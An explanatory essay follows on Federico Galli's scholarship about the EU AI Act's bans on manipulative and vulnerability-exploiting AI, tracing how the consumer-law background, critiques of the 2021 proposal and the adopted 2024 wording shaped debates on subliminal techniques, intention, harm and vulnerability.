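# Federico Galli on the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative and exploitative AI

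## Galli's starting point in consumer law, 2019–2020

Federico Galli is an Italian legal scholar who studies data protection, consumer law and the regulation of artificial intelligence. He is an assistant professor of legal informatics and computer law at the University of Bologna. He earned his law degree there, and his doctorate jointly from Bologna and the University of Luxembourg. His curriculum vitae (Galli, 2026) includes a Springer book, *Algorithmic Marketing and EU Law on Unfair Commercial Practices* (2022), a study of targeted advertising for the European Parliament with Giovanni Sartor and Francesca Lagioia (2021), and an article with Claudio Novelli on the meanings of vulnerability in the EU's AI Act (2024). Many of the other publications listed are about software that analyses court decisions.

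Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, prohibits a short list of practices. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that distorts behaviour with the same actual or likely harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

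Galli was writing about manipulation before the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. He then focused on marketing, which he assessed under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), the EU's general law against misleading, aggressive and otherwise unfair conduct by traders towards consumers.

### How the directive works

The UCPD dates from 2005 and covers nearly everything a trader does to promote, sell or supply a product to consumers. Within its field a member state may be neither stricter nor laxer. Galli (2021), in *Algorithmic Business and EU Law on Fair Trading*, his doctoral thesis, describes three layers of rules, which a court or authority should apply from the most specific to the most general:

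1. A blacklist in Annex I names 31 practices that are always unfair, such as giving consumers the false impression that they have won a prize.
2. Articles 6 to 8 prohibit misleading and aggressive practices. A practice misleads if it contains false information, deceives by its presentation even though the facts are correct, or leaves out information that the consumer needs. It is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, with or without physical force, in a way that significantly limits the ability to make an informed decision.
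3. The general clause in Article 5 is the safety net. It makes a practice unfair if it is contrary to professional diligence and also materially distorts consumers' economic behaviour, or is likely to. Professional diligence is the skill and care that people may reasonably expect of a trader, judged by honest market practice and good faith.

Outside the blacklist, a practice is unfair only if it leads, or is likely to lead, the consumer "to take a transactional decision that he would not have taken otherwise". Nobody has to prove an actual loss. Transactional decisions include whether to buy, on what terms, and whether to keep the product or exercise a right under the contract. The Court of Justice of the EU has held that they also include the decision to enter a shop.

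This test uses the average consumer, whom the Court described in a 1998 judgment as reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. That standard reflects how people ought to behave in a market. If a practice targets a particular group, the test uses the average member of that group. Article 5(3) also protects clearly identifiable groups who are particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. It applies only if the trader could reasonably foresee the effect and the practice is likely to distort the behaviour of that group alone. It is unclear whether the rule still applies if an advertisement also sways other people.

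### Prediction and feedback

*Commercial manipulation in the time of AI* (Galli, 2019), a blog post from Galli's doctoral years, described a move in marketing from "Know Your Customer" to "Make Them Click". Under the older motto, a seller finds out what people already like and tailors the offer to it. Galli thought big data changed the scale of this approach but not its logic, since people remained in control of their preferences. He saw automated experimentation as new, because a system could show an advertisement, register the response, change the advertisement and try again.

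Galli (2020) developed the idea at length the next year in *AI and consumer manipulation*, an article in the *Católica Law Review*. He borrowed a definition from the American jurist Cass Sunstein, who considers an act manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The definition draws on a psychology of two systems of thought, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and reflective. The manipulator exploits the biases of the fast system and keeps the slow one out of the decision. Persuasion and manipulation differ by degree, and the case for legal intervention grows as the manipulator's motive becomes more self-serving and the attempt to bypass deliberation more successful.

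Galli observes that companies act for profit, though their interests often coincide with the customer's. The two diverge when, for instance, a system could show a free video but shows a paid one because it brings in revenue. AI matters mostly because it makes companies more successful at steering customers toward the choice that earns more.

His main example is a company whose algorithm chooses from a set of online advertisements to get a consumer to click. The algorithm first uses the data it holds on this consumer to estimate the probability of a click for each version, taking into account price, layout, colour, font, timing, and nudges such as defaults and rankings. The data can be intimate, and Galli cites research in which machine learning inferred personality traits from social media profiles, and mood, attention or stress from speech, text and video.

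The algorithm then uses the consumer's response, a click or no click, to update its estimates and pick another version. The cycle repeats until the consumer clicks and the algorithm has learnt which settings produced the click. This is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error towards a goal its designer sets. The company need not know much about the consumer beforehand. Repeated trials can also show the company which change in the advertisement causes a click, whereas correlations in past data indicate only that people of this sort tend to click.

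Galli thinks prediction increases the risk of manipulation, because traders have more to work with, and the feedback loop changes the nature of that risk. People can learn to distrust a salesman's tricks, but he thinks they have much less chance against a process that keeps adjusting to their reactions. He concludes that manipulation becomes "a structural feature" of marketing that uses such systems.

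The step from the example to that conclusion is the weakest part of the article. The advertisement is hypothetical, and Galli reports no measurement of how much such a loop changes what people actually buy. A click on the tenth version may also mean that the system has finally found something the person wanted. Neither the example nor a system that learns only from behaviour distinguishes that case from manipulation.

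### What the directive catches and what it misses

Galli sees several strengths in the UCPD, including its open, technology-neutral wording. Its ban on undue influence seems to fit a company that holds far more information than its customers and also builds the interface through which they choose. The directive requires only that a practice be likely to distort consumers' behaviour, which suits practices whose effects are probabilistic. Galli also takes up legal scholar Natali Helberger's point that the directive concerns what kind of information economy people want to live in, as well as individual purchases.

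His list of faults is longer. The average consumer standard assumes a rational person, which conflicts with what behavioural economics has found about real people. The rule on vulnerable consumers covers fixed traits but not vulnerability that arises from a situation, such as not knowing the language or the technology. The concept of professional diligence has been developed so little that lawyers mostly skip it and focus on whether a practice distorts consumers' behaviour.

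AI adds two structural problems for the directive. First, if traders persuade each person differently, the harm also varies from person to person, and there is no average consumer to judge it by. Even a careful, well-informed person may become vulnerable at some moment of the day because the trader has worked out how to make them so. Second, oversight breaks down. Authorities could monitor billboards and television, but a personalised advertisement reaches one screen, companies keep their algorithms secret, and a consumer who notices the trick often loses too little to complain.

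EU legislators had just amended the UCPD and three other consumer directives through Directive 2019/2161 when Galli wrote. The directive requires online marketplaces to explain how they rank offers, and traders to tell consumers when an algorithm has personalised a price. Galli considers this partial protection. Both duties require only disclosure, so a trader who complies may keep steering consumers as before.

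He looked to the United States for stronger rules. The DETOUR Act, a bill two senators introduced in April 2019, would have banned large online platforms from using dark patterns (interface designs that steer users into choices against their interests) to obtain consent or personal data. Platforms would also have needed users' informed consent before dividing them into groups for behavioural experiments, and an internal board would have had to approve the experiments. At least every 90 days, platforms would have had to tell users and the public about any experiments intended to promote engagement or sales.

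Galli was most interested in the part about experiments. The economist Hal Varian has described reinforcement learning as a type of sequential experimentation. If the bill's definition covers this, a platform that runs the advertisement loop would presumably have to explain how the loop works and how it affects decisions. Galli left this reading open, and he expected the bill to take a long time to become law, if it ever did. He still drew two lessons for the EU: secrecy about algorithms and experiments on consumers could not continue, and legislators could set general prohibitions and disclosure duties while industry bodies, under independent supervision, wrote the technical standards.

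### Manipulation and vulnerability in the thesis

Galli defended his thesis in May 2021 and returned to the same field in his 2022 book. In the thesis, he uses "manipulation" as a legal term for the unfair distortion of consumers' economic behaviour, without settling the wider dispute over its definition.

Galli's central criticism concerns material distortion, the requirement that a practice lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have taken. The test assumes that a consumer already has preferences and would choose the option that suits her if the trader did not interfere. But a personalising system guesses what she might want and arranges her options accordingly, so a judge has no uninfluenced choice to compare with the one she made. Galli gives the example of Jane, who buys garden plants and then receives an advertisement for organic cosmetics, because the system has found that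 keen gardeners tend to buy beauty products on Friday afternoons. A judge can hardly tell whether she would have bought the cosmetics anyway, and the 20 euros she spends may not count as material. Yet Galli holds that many small influences of this kind can together be more effective than mass advertising.

On the prevailing reading, the UCPD does not require an intention to distort consumers' behaviour. Galli notes that in a machine-learning system the only discernible intention may be to maximise clicks or sales. The people who run the system may not understand why a given design works.

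The rule on aggressive practices does not clearly fill the gap. *Orange Polska* concerned telephone contracts that customers had to accept or refuse in front of a courier. The Court held that the courier's presence was not aggressive in itself, and that undue influence required something more, such as hurrying the customer. The scholars Eliza Mik and Anne-Lise Sibony conclude that soft steering by an interface is not undue influence. Galli is less sure, because an option to decline does little for someone who lacks the practical means to use it. He concludes that the law is unclear, and suggests adding to the blacklist and discussing which algorithmic strategies the law should ban as such.

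The example in the thesis that best conveys his worry is Alice, an 18-year-old who has been reading diet websites and blogs about weight and depression all week. Friends have invited her out on Saturday night, and as she wonders what to wear, Facebook shows her a leather jacket at a 30 per cent discount with the line "Ready for the night?" She spends her week's pocket money on it. The advertisement works because the system has picked a moment when she is likely to buy, though nothing in it is false. Galli suggests treating such cases under the requirement of professional diligence, which a trader would breach by using emotional information in a way it should know is likely to distort behaviour. This would give that neglected requirement some content, though he concedes that no member state had moved in this direction.

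Alice also fits badly under the rule on vulnerable consumers. Her age might count, but she was vulnerable because of her mood that evening. Galli's chapter on vulnerability therefore shifts the focus from people's traits towards their situations. Cognitive biases affect people generally, so anyone may be vulnerable depending on how a choice is presented to them. He sees a first sign of this shift in the Court's *Teekanne* judgment, on a fruit tea whose packaging showed raspberries and vanilla flowers that the tea did not contain. The Court accepted that a correct list of ingredients might not correct the false impression. Marketing software also sorts people into groups that nobody would recognise. Galli's example is a cluster of overweight men of certain ages who smoke, drive a used car and live in poorer areas. They do not know that they belong to it, and its membership changes with their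 behaviour online, so a rule for clearly identifiable groups fits it badly.

Galli reports the theorist Alyson Cole's objection that if everyone is vulnerable, the word no longer picks out those who most need help. He does not fully answer it. He still treats children, older people and people with mental illness as especially vulnerable, and says he aims to explore the ground between the vulnerable consumer and the average one without finally defining either.

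The practices that worried Galli were rankings, recommendations, default settings and targeted advertisements, all routine in online commerce. Each may do little harm to any one person, often without anyone intending it, and the people affected need not belong to a protected group. A ban limited to hidden signals, deliberate schemes, grave injury or fixed categories of vulnerable people would not apply to most of these practices. Someone who shared Galli's views would therefore judge any ban on manipulative AI by whether it covered what online shops do every day. That standard is demanding, and one can reasonably reject it, since an outright ban is a crude remedy for small harms and consumer law already examines practices case by case. In 2020, Galli himself put more weight on disclosure, outside scrutiny and design standards than on new prohibitions.

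## Criticism of the Commission's proposal, 2021–2022

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, shortly after a draft had leaked. The leaked draft would have banned AI that manipulates people's behaviour, opinions or decisions "through choice architectures or other elements of user interfaces", to their detriment. A choice architecture is the way someone arranges another person's options. The draft would also have banned AI that "exploits information or prediction about a person or group of persons" to target their vulnerabilities, in wording that the American privacy group EPIC (2021) quoted.

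Both bans were narrower in the published proposal. Article 5(1)(a) now applied to AI that "deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause physical or psychological harm to that person or another. Article 5(1)(b) applied to AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of a specific group due to age or physical or mental disability, with the same purpose and kinds of harm.

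Galli responded in December 2021 with an article on the whole proposal in the Italian journal *i-lex*, written with three Bologna colleagues, Giuseppe Contissa, Francesco Godano and Galileo Sartor. *Il regolamento europeo sull'intelligenza artificiale* (Contissa, Galli and colleagues, 2021) observes that the leaked draft defined manipulation by the digital interface through which it works, whereas the proposal required one specific action, the use of subliminal techniques. The proposal also narrowed the effects covered from any detriment, including a detrimental opinion, to distorted behaviour that leads to physical or psychological harm.

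They do not make the same comparison for Article 5(1)(b), which changed at least as much. Under the leaked wording, using a prediction about a single person's vulnerability could have been enough for the ban to apply. Much of the marketing Galli had been studying used such predictions.

### Objections to the ban on subliminal techniques

Contissa and colleagues find both the phrase "subliminal techniques" and the reference to consciousness unclear. They think the English word "consciousness" gives the ban a philosophical meaning that lies outside the law. They ask whether the ban still covers the practices named in the leaked draft, such as dark patterns and hypernudging (steering people with personalised prompts that are continually adjusted to data about their behaviour). Users can see both on their screens, so the ban might not cover either if "subliminal" has its ordinary meaning.

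The harm requirement raises different problems. Physical harm is easy to recognise, but the authors find it hard to imagine how manipulation by AI would cause it. They call the Commission's example rather implausible: an inaudible sound in lorry drivers' cabins that pushes them to drive for longer than is healthy and safe, with AI used to find the most effective frequency. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, were harsher, writing that the Commission's examples "border on the fantastical". The example for Article 5(1)(b) was a talking doll that draws a child into increasingly dangerous behaviour under the guise of a game.

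*What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, a 2023 paper by Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues that was funded by Huawei, describes an experiment somewhat similar to the lorry example. It used vibrations in the seat and seatbelt to tell drivers how much energy they were consuming. The data suggested that people drove more economically, including those who reported not noticing the vibrations. But the paper also reviews evidence that subliminal effects tend to vanish within about a tenth of a second and seem to trigger only actions that a person already intends. A sound would need a far greater effect than this to keep a tired driver on the road for hours.

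Contissa and colleagues find psychological harm more plausible, because systems increasingly recognise people's emotional states and act on them. But they consider it hard to measure. Without clear indicators, psychological harm is subjective, and someone could argue that a targeted advertisement causes it whenever the recipient feels annoyed at the intrusion.

They also object that the proposal leaves out economic and social harm, which would exclude many practices that people consider risky, such as targeted advertising and recommender systems that steer what people buy, or systems that steer their political preferences. In a footnote they add that the UCPD applies to economic harm in any case. The gap for purchases is therefore smaller than their main text suggests, although Galli had already found many faults in the directive. The gap remains for political preferences, because the directive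 covers only what traders do to consumers.

The authors welcome the Commission's recognition that AI can manipulate people, but fear that the ban will remain a declaration of intent with no practical application. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius similarly conclude that the two prohibitions "may have little practical impact", and add that harm often accumulates without any single event serious enough to prove. The Dutch organisation ALLAI, in *AIA in-depth #2*, also thinks that the ban covers only a very rare and narrow set of practices.

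While some critics wanted a stronger ban, Grady (2022) argued in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic* that the proposal rested on unfounded fears of mind control, that other laws made the ban unnecessary, and that it would hold back legitimate uses of AI in Europe. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also say that the bans add little to existing EU law. The main disagreement is about whether existing law is good enough. Galli's earlier work on the UCPD is a reason to doubt that it is, at least for personalised marketing. The ban also seemed to cover too little to do much damage to legitimate AI, unless courts read "subliminal" very broadly.

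### Objections to the ban on exploiting vulnerable groups

Contissa and colleagues praise the proposal's attention to weaker groups but ask what Article 5(1)(b) adds to Article 5(1)(a). Part of the answer is that Article 5(1)(b), as worded, does not require a subliminal technique, so it could cover a doll that talks to a child openly.

They also complain that the proposal does not explain what "exploits" means. They suggest that exploitation may differ from manipulation, and that using information about people can itself make them vulnerable. They think the ban would seem to cover a system that uses someone's age to promote children's products. This reading is too broad, because the ban also required actual or likely physical or psychological harm, and most toy advertisements would not meet that condition.

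The authors then ask why the proposal protects people on account of age and disability but not, for example, financial vulnerability. In their view, it slavishly follows the UCPD's rule on vulnerable consumers. In one respect it was narrower, since the UCPD also mentions credulity. The presidency of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had already proposed in 2021 to add people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation.

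Contissa and colleagues considered a longer list insufficient and proposed two broader ideas of vulnerability. The first includes external and temporary factors as well as personal traits, as Galli's thesis had done. The second, structural vulnerability, means that anyone can be vulnerable to an AI system because of how the system works, whatever their personal traits. They connect this with how little the average citizen knows about the technology and with how reliable the systems are. They offer no legal wording for structural vulnerability, but hope the EU will take a more ambitious position.

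The Australian legal scholar Cohen (2023) similarly argues in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* that the proposal treats certain groups as vulnerable and assumes that everyone else can look after themselves. Yet machine learning is powerful because it can find a particular person's weak spots at a particular moment and adapt the appeal to them. Cohen would therefore have the law target hidden attempts to change someone's behaviour by using weaknesses inferred from their profile. People could still choose an app that pushes them to drink less or save money, provided they know which techniques it uses and agree to them.

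Cohen's approach is the easier of the two to turn into a rule. An authority would look for evidence that a system had inferred a person's weakness and acted on it. If vulnerability is structural, everyone who uses the system is vulnerable, and it is unclear what an authority should look for beyond the system itself. Article 5(1)(b) would then come close to a general ban on harmful manipulation by AI, with no requirement that the techniques be subliminal. That may be a good result, since it would restore much of what the Commission removed from the leaked draft. But it is a large change to make by reinterpreting the word "vulnerability", and the article does not discuss its consequences.

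### Vagueness and narrowness

Contissa and colleagues criticise the bans as both vague and narrow, without separating the two complaints. The vague terms are "subliminal", "consciousness", "psychological harm" and "exploits", which the Commission could have clarified through definitions, examples or official guidance. The proposal clearly leaves out economic harm, social harm and financial vulnerability, and only an amendment could add them.

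A more precise ban can also be narrower. The clearest example is "subliminal technique", which the proposal did not define. Bermúdez and colleagues set out the usual definition in psychology, which relies on two thresholds. A stimulus above the objective threshold is strong enough to affect behaviour, and one above the subjective threshold is strong enough for the person to notice it. Subliminal stimuli lie between the two, so a subliminal technique on this narrow definition is an attempt to influence people through a stimulus they do not notice.

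Risto Uuk, in the Future of Life Institute's *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2022), shows how little a ban on subliminal techniques would cover. In his example, sensors detect when someone last filled a water bottle, and a system shows that person a Coca-Cola commercial just as they become thirsty. They may not know that an algorithm chose the moment, but the technique is not subliminal because they can see the commercial. Uuk cites Galli's 2020 article on the opacity of AI and on the exploitation of consumers' weaknesses. He recommends deleting the word "subliminal" so that the ban applies to any manipulative technique. EPIC had asked for the same, and Google and Facebook had also complained that the term was unclear.

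Even the narrow definition is hard to apply. Cohen points out that the threshold of perception varies between people, and in the same person when they are tired or hungry. It also depends on attention. For example, an airline's website may preselect a paid seat and put the free option in small print at the bottom of the page, where it is visible but many customers will miss it. A legal standard based on the average person gives less protection to people whose perception is weaker, while one based on the actual person may make a company liable for a lapse of attention it did nothing to cause. Galli had raised much the same problem about the average consumer in the UCPD.

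Bermúdez and colleagues prefer a broad definition that covers techniques that aim to influence people who are likely to remain unaware of the attempt, how it works, or its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs. They found support in a later draft from the Council. Its introductory recitals also mentioned techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. Recitals do not bind courts, but judges can use them to interpret an unclear provision.

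On the broad definition, hypernudging and many dark patterns would count as subliminal. So would much ordinary advertising, because few people know how an advertisement affects them. Whether a practice is banned would therefore depend mostly on the other conditions, distortion and harm. Bermúdez and colleagues partly accept this, since they offer their definition as an ethical guide for design teams and do not promise that it will satisfy the law. The definition would answer the objection that dark patterns escape the ban, except for those that cost people money without injuring their health.

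### Intention

Both bans applied only to AI that someone placed on the market or used "in order to" distort behaviour. Contissa and colleagues quote this phrase without objecting to it, which is surprising because Galli, in his thesis the same year, doubted whether one could find an intention to distort behaviour behind a marketing system.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the intention requirement much more weight. They argue that few vendors would admit that they intend to distort anyone's behaviour. They add that a vendor can sell a general-purpose system and leave the customer to set it up for manipulation, much as some companies market stalking software as a way to keep track of children. The European consumer organisation BEUC wanted the wording on intention deleted, because AI can manipulate people without anyone intending it. Cohen also finds it unclear whether the intention had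 to extend to the harm or only to the distortion, and thinks the recitals favoured the latter.

A different solution is to define intention by what a system does. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, take up research that calls an AI system manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. By that time the European Parliament had proposed to extend the ban to purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the paper tries to say what such techniques are. An incentive exists if the behaviour increases the reward that the system receives in training, or reduces its loss, which is a measure of error. As for intention, a system aims at an outcome through an action if four conditions hold:

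- other actions are available to it;
- it can recognise when the outcome occurs;
- it predicts that the action will lead to the outcome;
- the outcome is advantageous to it.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of the specific ways in which the system is trying to change them.

The advertising loop in Galli's 2020 article appears to meet all four conditions, with a click as the outcome. This shows only that the system aims at clicks, not that it gets them by distorting behaviour. The proposal also concerned the intentions of the people who sell or use a system, so a court would still need a reason to attribute the system's aim to them.

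### Banning techniques or data

Contissa and colleagues wanted legislators to specify which practices endanger people's autonomy, and gave two examples, each in one sentence, of rules that might do so. The law could ban certain machine-learning techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in video games, financial markets and social networks, where people easily become addicted. It could also ban the use of certain sensitive data depending on the context, such as biometric data in marketing or information about political opinions on social networks.

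An authority could enforce rules of this type by examining how a company built its system and what data the system uses, without having to prove intention, unawareness or psychological harm. The rules would replace vague terms with fairly concrete ones. They would also apply before anyone had suffered harm, which suits practices that affect each person only slightly.

The ban on reinforcement learning is the weaker of the two proposals, because objections made earlier in the same article apply equally to it. The article criticises the Commission for defining AI partly by a list of techniques, which included reinforcement learning. It argues that the boundaries between techniques are not always clear, and that a list covers harmless systems while missing dangerous ones. Its examples are Frank, which allocated bookings to Deliveroo's riders, and Parcoursup, which France used for university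 admissions. Both had serious effects on people's lives, and neither necessarily used a technique on the list.

Franklin and colleagues locate the incentive to manipulate in the reward or loss, and many training methods can use either. A social network could replace reinforcement learning with an ordinary model, retrained every night to predict which posts will keep people scrolling, and achieve much the same result. The ban would also cover a game studio that uses reinforcement learning to train computer opponents, or a gambling site that uses it to work out when a customer needs a break. A rule about what the system may optimise, such as time spent on a social network, would address the problem more directly.

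Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act*, wanted to extend the idea of harm to people's time and their right to an unmanipulated opinion. *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a commentary on the OECD's AI website, makes a similar case about time and autonomy, and also proposes regulating any experiment that materially alters people's behaviour without their informed consent. This proposal resembles the part of the American DETOUR bill that had interested Galli in 2020. Such a rule would cover the repeated trials in his advertising loop whatever the learning method, though clicking to consent could easily become a formality.

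The ban on data is more practical, and EU legislators were considering something like it at the time. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the Commission's 2021 proposal on political advertising would have banned targeting that uses or infers sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or religious beliefs, unless the person explicitly consented. Including inferred data is important because a ban on collecting sensitive data would achieve little if companies could work out the same facts from other information. Cohen explains that a model trained on data from people who share it can infer things about others with the same observable traits, even if those others withhold their own data.

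Even if a ban covered inferences, its effect would depend on which data it listed. A rule against using biometric data in marketing would not have stopped the advertisement that reached Alice in Galli's thesis, because the clues to her mood came from her browsing.

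## The adopted ban and Galli's reading of vulnerability, 2024

The European Parliament approved the final text of the AI Act on 13 March 2024. Both bans cover placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it. They bind providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, and deployers, who use it under their authority. Legislators had rewritten most of the rest of their wording since the Commission's 2021 proposal. The table compares that proposal, which Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023) reprint in *Regulating AI*, with the adopted wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*.

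| Element | Proposal, 2021 | Adopted text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Technique, Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal | Subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Who is vulnerable, Article 5(1)(b) | A specific group | A person or a specific group |
| Source of vulnerability, Article 5(1)(b) | Age, physical or mental disability | Age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation |
| Link to distortion, both bans | "In order to" materially distort behaviour | With the objective, or the effect, of materially distorting behaviour |
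| Effect on the decision, Article 5(1)(a) | No separate condition | Appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision, leading to a decision the person would not otherwise have taken |
| Harm, both bans | Physical or psychological, caused or likely | Significant, caused or reasonably likely |

### Which objections the new wording met

EPIC and Uuk had wanted to delete the word "subliminal". Legislators kept it but added manipulative and deceptive techniques, which has much the same effect. *Recital 29*, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, uses "subliminal" narrowly, for sounds, images or video that people cannot perceive. The added techniques include some that people notice but cannot control or resist. A visible dark pattern can therefore fall under Article 5(1)(a) even though it is not subliminal.

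The Act does not define "manipulative" or "deceptive". Zhong and colleagues, writing about Parliament's very similar draft of June 2023, suggest that manipulation interferes with how a person judges, while deception gives the person false information to judge by. By this distinction, a countdown clock that rushes a buyer is manipulative, and it is also deceptive if nothing changes when it reaches zero.

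The change on intention is just as important. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had objected that few vendors would admit to wanting to distort anyone's behaviour, and now a distorting effect is enough. Under Recital 29, the provider or deployer need not intend the harm either, which settles Cohen's question. But the word "purposefully", which appears in Article 5(1)(a) and not in Article 5(1)(b), brings back some of the old difficulty. If a company tells its system only to maximise clicks, and the system learns to wear people down, the effect may be a distortion, but it is unclear whether anyone has purposefully used a manipulative technique.

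Article 5(1)(a) now also requires that the technique impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so cause a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The proposal did not spell out this condition, which is close to the UCPD's test. In his thesis, Galli objects to that test because a judge has no uninfluenced choice for comparison. The same objection now applies to the AI Act, but Galli does not raise it in his 2024 paper.

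Contissa and colleagues had complained that the proposal left out economic and social harm. Recital 29 now mentions financial interests alongside physical and psychological health, and it includes harm that accumulates over time. It is less clear whether the ban covers social and political harm. The recital introduces its list with "in particular", which leaves room for other kinds of harm, but it names none. Under the recital, common and legitimate commercial practices, for example in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law.

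The list of vulnerabilities grew, but by less than some had hoped. In *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021), BEUC had asked for Article 5(1)(b) to cover people whom companies target through "persuasion profiles" and people in temporary distress, such as grief. Parliament's version of June 2023, quoted by Zhong and colleagues, partly met this request by including a person's "known or predicted personality traits". That wording would have fitted much of the marketing Galli had studied, but the final text omits it. Legislators did extend the ban to cover individuals, so an authority can now act without first identifying a group.

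### The gaps Galli finds in Article 5(1)(b)

Galli and Novelli (2024), in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, a paper in the Italian *BioLaw Journal*, count 19 mentions of vulnerability in the Act but find no definition. Claudio Novelli, a postdoctoral researcher at Bologna, wrote the sections on vulnerability as a component of risk, the technical weaknesses of AI systems, and vulnerable people whom high-risk systems may harm as a side effect. Galli wrote the sections on Article 5(1)(b), power relations, and the meaning of vulnerability that is missing from the Act, including the proposal for adding it. They wrote the introduction and conclusion together.

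Galli thinks the Act improves on the UCPD because it treats vulnerability as something that depends on context and can affect anyone. He links this to the philosopher Florencia Luna, who describes vulnerability as layers that may overlap and may be temporary. This reading is generous, because the ban lists only three sources of vulnerability. In *Vulnerability. Some Remarks on the Role of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, an article in the same issue, Dadà (2024) finds the universal sense of vulnerability almost absent from the Act. The gaps Galli goes on to describe support Dadà's view more than his own.

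The ban refers to "any of the vulnerabilities" of a person or group, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Galli concludes that this list is probably closed. Bello y Villarino (2025), in *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement*, considers this unclear and favours a much wider reading, which would cover a mixture of personality traits, past addictions and differences in how people think at a particular moment. One of his examples is a system that collects the anniversaries of relatives' deaths to offer people certain services. The words "due to" are hard to reconcile with such a wide reading, and Galli's is more natural.

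*Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, identifies many people whom the Act's closed list leaves out: workers, people who are ill but not disabled, gamblers, social media addicts and anyone who has suffered gender-based violence. "Disability" does not cover them, because the Act borrows a definition that requires a long-term impairment. The essay identifies one way to include them, a broad reading of "specific social situation". Galli later used the same phrase for a different purpose.

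Galli also finds that Article 5(1)(b) does not mention temporary hardship, such as short-term unemployment, recent migration or a brief financial crisis. Nor does the Act address how vulnerabilities combine. A child who lives in poverty may be easier to exploit than either a poor adult or a child from a rich and well-educated family, and good support can offset an otherwise serious weakness. The Act gives no criteria for weighing these factors or for deciding who belongs to a vulnerable group. Soon afterwards, the European Commission accepted in its non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* that temporary unemployment and over-indebtedness may count under Article 5(1)(b).

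### Using a weakness and ignoring it

Galli's most useful question is what an AI system must do to "exploit" a vulnerability. The system may need to have information about a person's weakness and use it, or it may be enough that the system's actions harm a vulnerable person. Galli gives an example of each.

Galli uses the term information-based exploitation for cases such as an advertising platform that infers from browsing and financial data that a user is short of money, then bombards them with advertisements for high-interest payday loans. The lender profits from the user's desperation. The term would apply whether someone gave the system the information or the system learned it from the user's behaviour. Galli adds in a footnote that he does not mean to attribute mental states to the software.

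In the other example, a system recommends healthcare services without considering what people can afford. A poor user goes into debt following its advice, or goes without necessary care because the recommended treatment costs too much. The harm occurs because the user is poor, but the system has made no use of that poverty.

Galli leaves the question open, but the wording of Article 5(1)(b) seems to answer most of it. A system must exploit a vulnerability, with the objective or effect of distorting behaviour. "Effect" therefore relaxes the condition about distortion but not the one about exploitation. The health recommender's failure to consider poverty is a fault, but it is not exploitation in the ordinary sense of the word. The recommender may not distort anyone's behaviour either, since it gives rich and poor users the same advice. Novelli's part of the paper supports this reading. Writing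 about the rules for high-risk systems, he contrasts vulnerability that a provider exploits under Article 5(1)(b) with vulnerability that a system merely has an impact on. His example is hiring software that marks down disabled applicants for employment gaps caused by medical treatment.

A harder case lies between Galli's two. Suppose an advertising system has no data on income and optimises only for clicks. It finds that people who browse at three in the morning and compare overdraft fees respond well to loan advertisements, so it shows them more. Nobody at the company decided to target people in debt, and the system labels nobody "poor". But it has learned a proxy for financial trouble and exploits it, so the case looks much more like the payday-loan example than the medical one. An information-based test can cover this case if "information" includes such proxies. Bello y Villarino would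 go further and treat reckless disregard for vulnerable people as a breach. That might cover a health company that knew its recommendations were ruining poor patients and carried on, provided the recommendations also distorted behaviour.

### From design to vulnerability

Galli next considers whether another part of the Act explains what AI contributes. Article 7(2)(h) requires the Commission, when revising the list of high-risk uses, to consider whether people are in a vulnerable position in relation to the deployer, for example because of status, authority, knowledge or economic circumstances. Galli finds this idea of vulnerability as a power relation promising, but he points out that AI does not create the relation. People who claim benefits depend on the authority that pays them whether or not it uses AI, and asylum seekers depend on border officials in the same way. The provision also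 only guides the Commission, so these people cannot invoke it directly.

The missing meaning, in his view, is vulnerability that comes from the interaction between a person and an AI system. He takes it from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use technology and how designers should build it. All interactions with AI involve some vulnerability, he argues, and its degree depends on five aspects of design:

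- **Purpose.** This means the social role of the system, such as adviser, carer, entertainer or coach. People may become attached to a therapeutic chatbot, rely on it too much and withdraw from other people. An app that tries to change someone's habits may push them further than they are comfortable with.
- **Context of use.** A device in the home can create intimacy and dependence. In a school, personalised teaching software may leave pupils lonelier and less attached to their class.
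- **Autonomy.** A self-driving car requires a great deal of trust from its passengers. Human supervision gives more control, but it also puts more mental strain on the supervisor, which Galli thinks one might also describe as vulnerability.
- **Mode of interaction.** Voice assistants feel familiar and can misunderstand people, while virtual reality can draw people away from the world around them.
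- **Appearance.** Humanoid robots evoke strong emotional responses. Chatbots have no body, but their conversation can create an illusion of understanding and empathy.

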